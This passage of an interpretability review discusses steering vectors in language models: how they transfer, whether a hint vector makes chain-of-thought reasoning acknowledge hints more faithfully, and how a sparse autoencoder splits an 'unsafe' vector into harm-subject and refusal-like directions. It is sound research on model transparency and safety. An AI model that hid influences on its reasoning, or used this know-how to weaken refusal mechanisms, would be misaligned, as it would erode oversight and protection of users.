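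Nguyen, Cox and colleagues found that a vector built from one hint or data set usually worked about as well on another as the vector built for that other one. The size of the effect depended mainly on which hint or data set they applied the vector to. Across data sets, a transferred vector's effect correlated at 0.97 with the effect of the vector built for the test questions, but at only 0.22 with its own effect on the questions it came from. Measuring the first two effects on separate questions, which removes shared noise, lowered the 0.97 to 0.75. A weak result in one setting therefore doesn't show that the contrast was poor, because the same vector may work well elsewhere.

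In these two studies, the researchers varied the wording, the hint or the method but kept the main comparison the same, either a behaviour against its opposite or mentioning a hint against ignoring it. When Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared a behaviour with its absence instead of its opposite, the average effect differed by a factor of five. The similar effects in the first two studies are therefore evidence that presentation matters little on average. They don't show that the choice of contrast class is unimportant.

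### What a successful vector changes

Even when a steering vector has a large effect, we need to check that the effect is labeled correctly. The vector in the hint experiments might make the model more honest about its reasoning, or it might only draw attention to the hint. If it only drew attention to the hint, the model should choose the hinted answer more often, but it didn't. On GPQA, Gemma-3 12B chose the hinted answer in 71% of cases without steering and 70% with it. Among those cases, the share whose reasoning didn't mention the hint fell from 48% to 42%. On MMLU, with the professor's opinion as the hint, that share fell from 31% to 5%.

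This makes "pay attention to the hint" a less likely description of the vector. The vector could still mean "mention the hint", whether or not the hint influenced the answer. When the hint was the professor's opinion on GPQA, acknowledgment rose from 55% to 62%, but the share of hinted answers that didn't mention the hint fell only from 39% to 37%. Most of the extra mentions were in reasoning that had not followed the hint. A model that reports influences it didn't have is no more faithful than one that hides them, and counting mentions doesn't distinguish between the two.

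### Why steering fails on some inputs

Averages also hide inputs on which a vector has the opposite effect. Across Braun's 36 data sets, steering made the target answer less likely for about a third of the questions. The share ranged from 3% in one data set to 50% in another.

Vectors from different kinds of prompt tended to succeed and fail on the same data sets, often with correlations above 0.8. They agreed much less on individual questions, where some pairs of vectors had negatively correlated effects. Two vectors can therefore have equal average effects yet help on different questions, which is hard to explain if both only add the same concept.

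Braun found that steering is more reliable when, in the training data, the activation differences for individual questions line up closely with the steering vector, and when the two sets of activations lie far apart along that vector compared with their spread. Braun's explanation is that some behaviours don't correspond to one direction in the model. The difference between showing and not showing such a behaviour points different ways for different questions, so no single vector can represent them all.

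The answer word could produce part of this pattern without any such complexity. In the standard CAA format, if nothing else varies, each difference has a cosine of |*b*| / √(|*b*|² + |*t*|²) with the balanced average. A behaviour with a small *b* then has low agreement even if its direction is perfectly consistent. In the example with *b* = (0, 1) and *t* = (3, 0), ten random pairs typically leave enough imbalance to lower the cosine with *b* to about 0.7, while 150 pairs bring it to about 0.97. In Braun's comparison, prompts without an answer word gave nearly stable vectors from only ten pairs, which fits this explanation. But those prompts also repeated the same instruction for every question, which would also make the differences agree.

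Low agreement also makes the average shorter, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel. A short vector will have a small effect when researchers add it without rescaling it. But length can't easily explain why some questions move the wrong way, since a shorter vector should still push in the same direction. Braun's explanation is more plausible for those questions. Alternatively, the vector may contain something whose effect depends on the input, as with the correctness vector that strengthened whatever answer the model already preferred.

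Activations may contain a distinction even when steering works poorly. For one of the least steerable data sets, the two sets of activations overlapped heavily along the difference in means (a pattern) but hardly at all along a fitted classifier's direction (a filter). This is only weak evidence that the model represents the behaviour clearly, because with 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, a classifier can almost always find such a separation in its own training data.

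The choice of layer can also weaken steering. For conscientiousness in Qwen2.5-3B, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues compared two methods that each chose three layers to steer. The average probability of the target answer was 52% with layers 21 to 23 and 85% with layers 33 to 35. The questions and answers were the same, so a researcher who had tried only the earlier layers might have blamed the contrast for the weaker effect.

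### Splitting one vector into several

A vector that mixes concepts may be easier to understand when split into parts. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) used answers to biomedical questions as the positive set and answers to general instructions as the contrast class. They paired each token's activation in the biomedical answers with the most similar activation from the general answers and took the difference. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network, to reconstruct each difference as a positively weighted sum of about four directions from a set of 16. Language models described how each direction changed a model's replies, and the researchers kept the directions that were relevant, consistent and distinct.

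Between two and four directions remained, depending on the model and layer. At a late layer of Qwen2.5-7B, steering with them produced text about cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease. At the same layer, the ordinary difference in means introduced topics that varied with the instruction, including mouse models, inflammation of the nervous system and even the fuel that cars burn in heavy traffic.

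To measure how consistent the effect of steering was, Hiramatsu and colleagues had a language model name the main concept that steering added to each of 128 replies, and calculated how similar the names were. The average similarity at that layer was 0.21 for the ordinary vector and 0.33 for the separate directions. Filtering accounts for some of the gain, because randomly chosen individual differences also became more consistent when filtered the same way.

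The number of directions found doesn't establish how many concepts "medical" has in the model, since Llama 3.1 8B gave two at one layer and four at another. The researchers claim only that the directions have distinguishable effects, not that they are perpendicular. The matching also changes the contrast slightly. Several medical tokens can be matched to the same general token, so the average of the matched differences no longer equals the original difference in means. It compares medical text with the general text most similar to it, which makes the general text a loosely matched negative set.

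### Recognising harm and refusing a request

The same study split a vector that many researchers would call "unsafe" into separate directions. The positive examples were the most harmful request-and-answer pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety-labelled dataset, and the negative examples were safe pairs. Most of the directions corresponded to harmful subjects, such as hacking, explosives, disinformation and emotional manipulation. But at three of the four layers examined across two models, at least one direction made replies describe the subject or the request as illegal, prohibited or unethical.

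This direction is closer to an objection than to a harmful subject. The autoencoder can use its directions only in positive amounts, so the objection is something the harmful texts have more of than the safe texts. The harmful texts are answers rather than refusals, so the component probably reflects the model's internal response to their content. A single "unsafe" vector therefore combines at least two things, recognising harm and being inclined to refuse.

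Harm and refusal normally occur together, so this contrast can't separate them. Suppose they are separate axes, and a request can have a value of 0 or 1 on each.

| Request | Position | Score on unsafe minus safe: (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a crime | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Summarise a news report about a bombing | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Give next week's lottery numbers | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Suggest a soup recipe | (0, 0) | 0 |

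The request for lottery numbers scores as high as the report about a bombing, even though the model should decline it because it can't know the numbers. If refusal is balanced across the two classes, as in the crossed design for test prompts, the result is (1, 0), a direction for harm alone.

The combined vector can also be narrower than its label. At the middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the combined "unsafe" vector mainly produced replies about cyberattacks. The concepts it introduced were more alike than those from the separate directions, with a similarity of 0.50 against an average of 0.44. The effect was consistent because the vector covered only one of the subjects in its positive set, so a consistent effect doesn't confirm that a vector's label is accurate.
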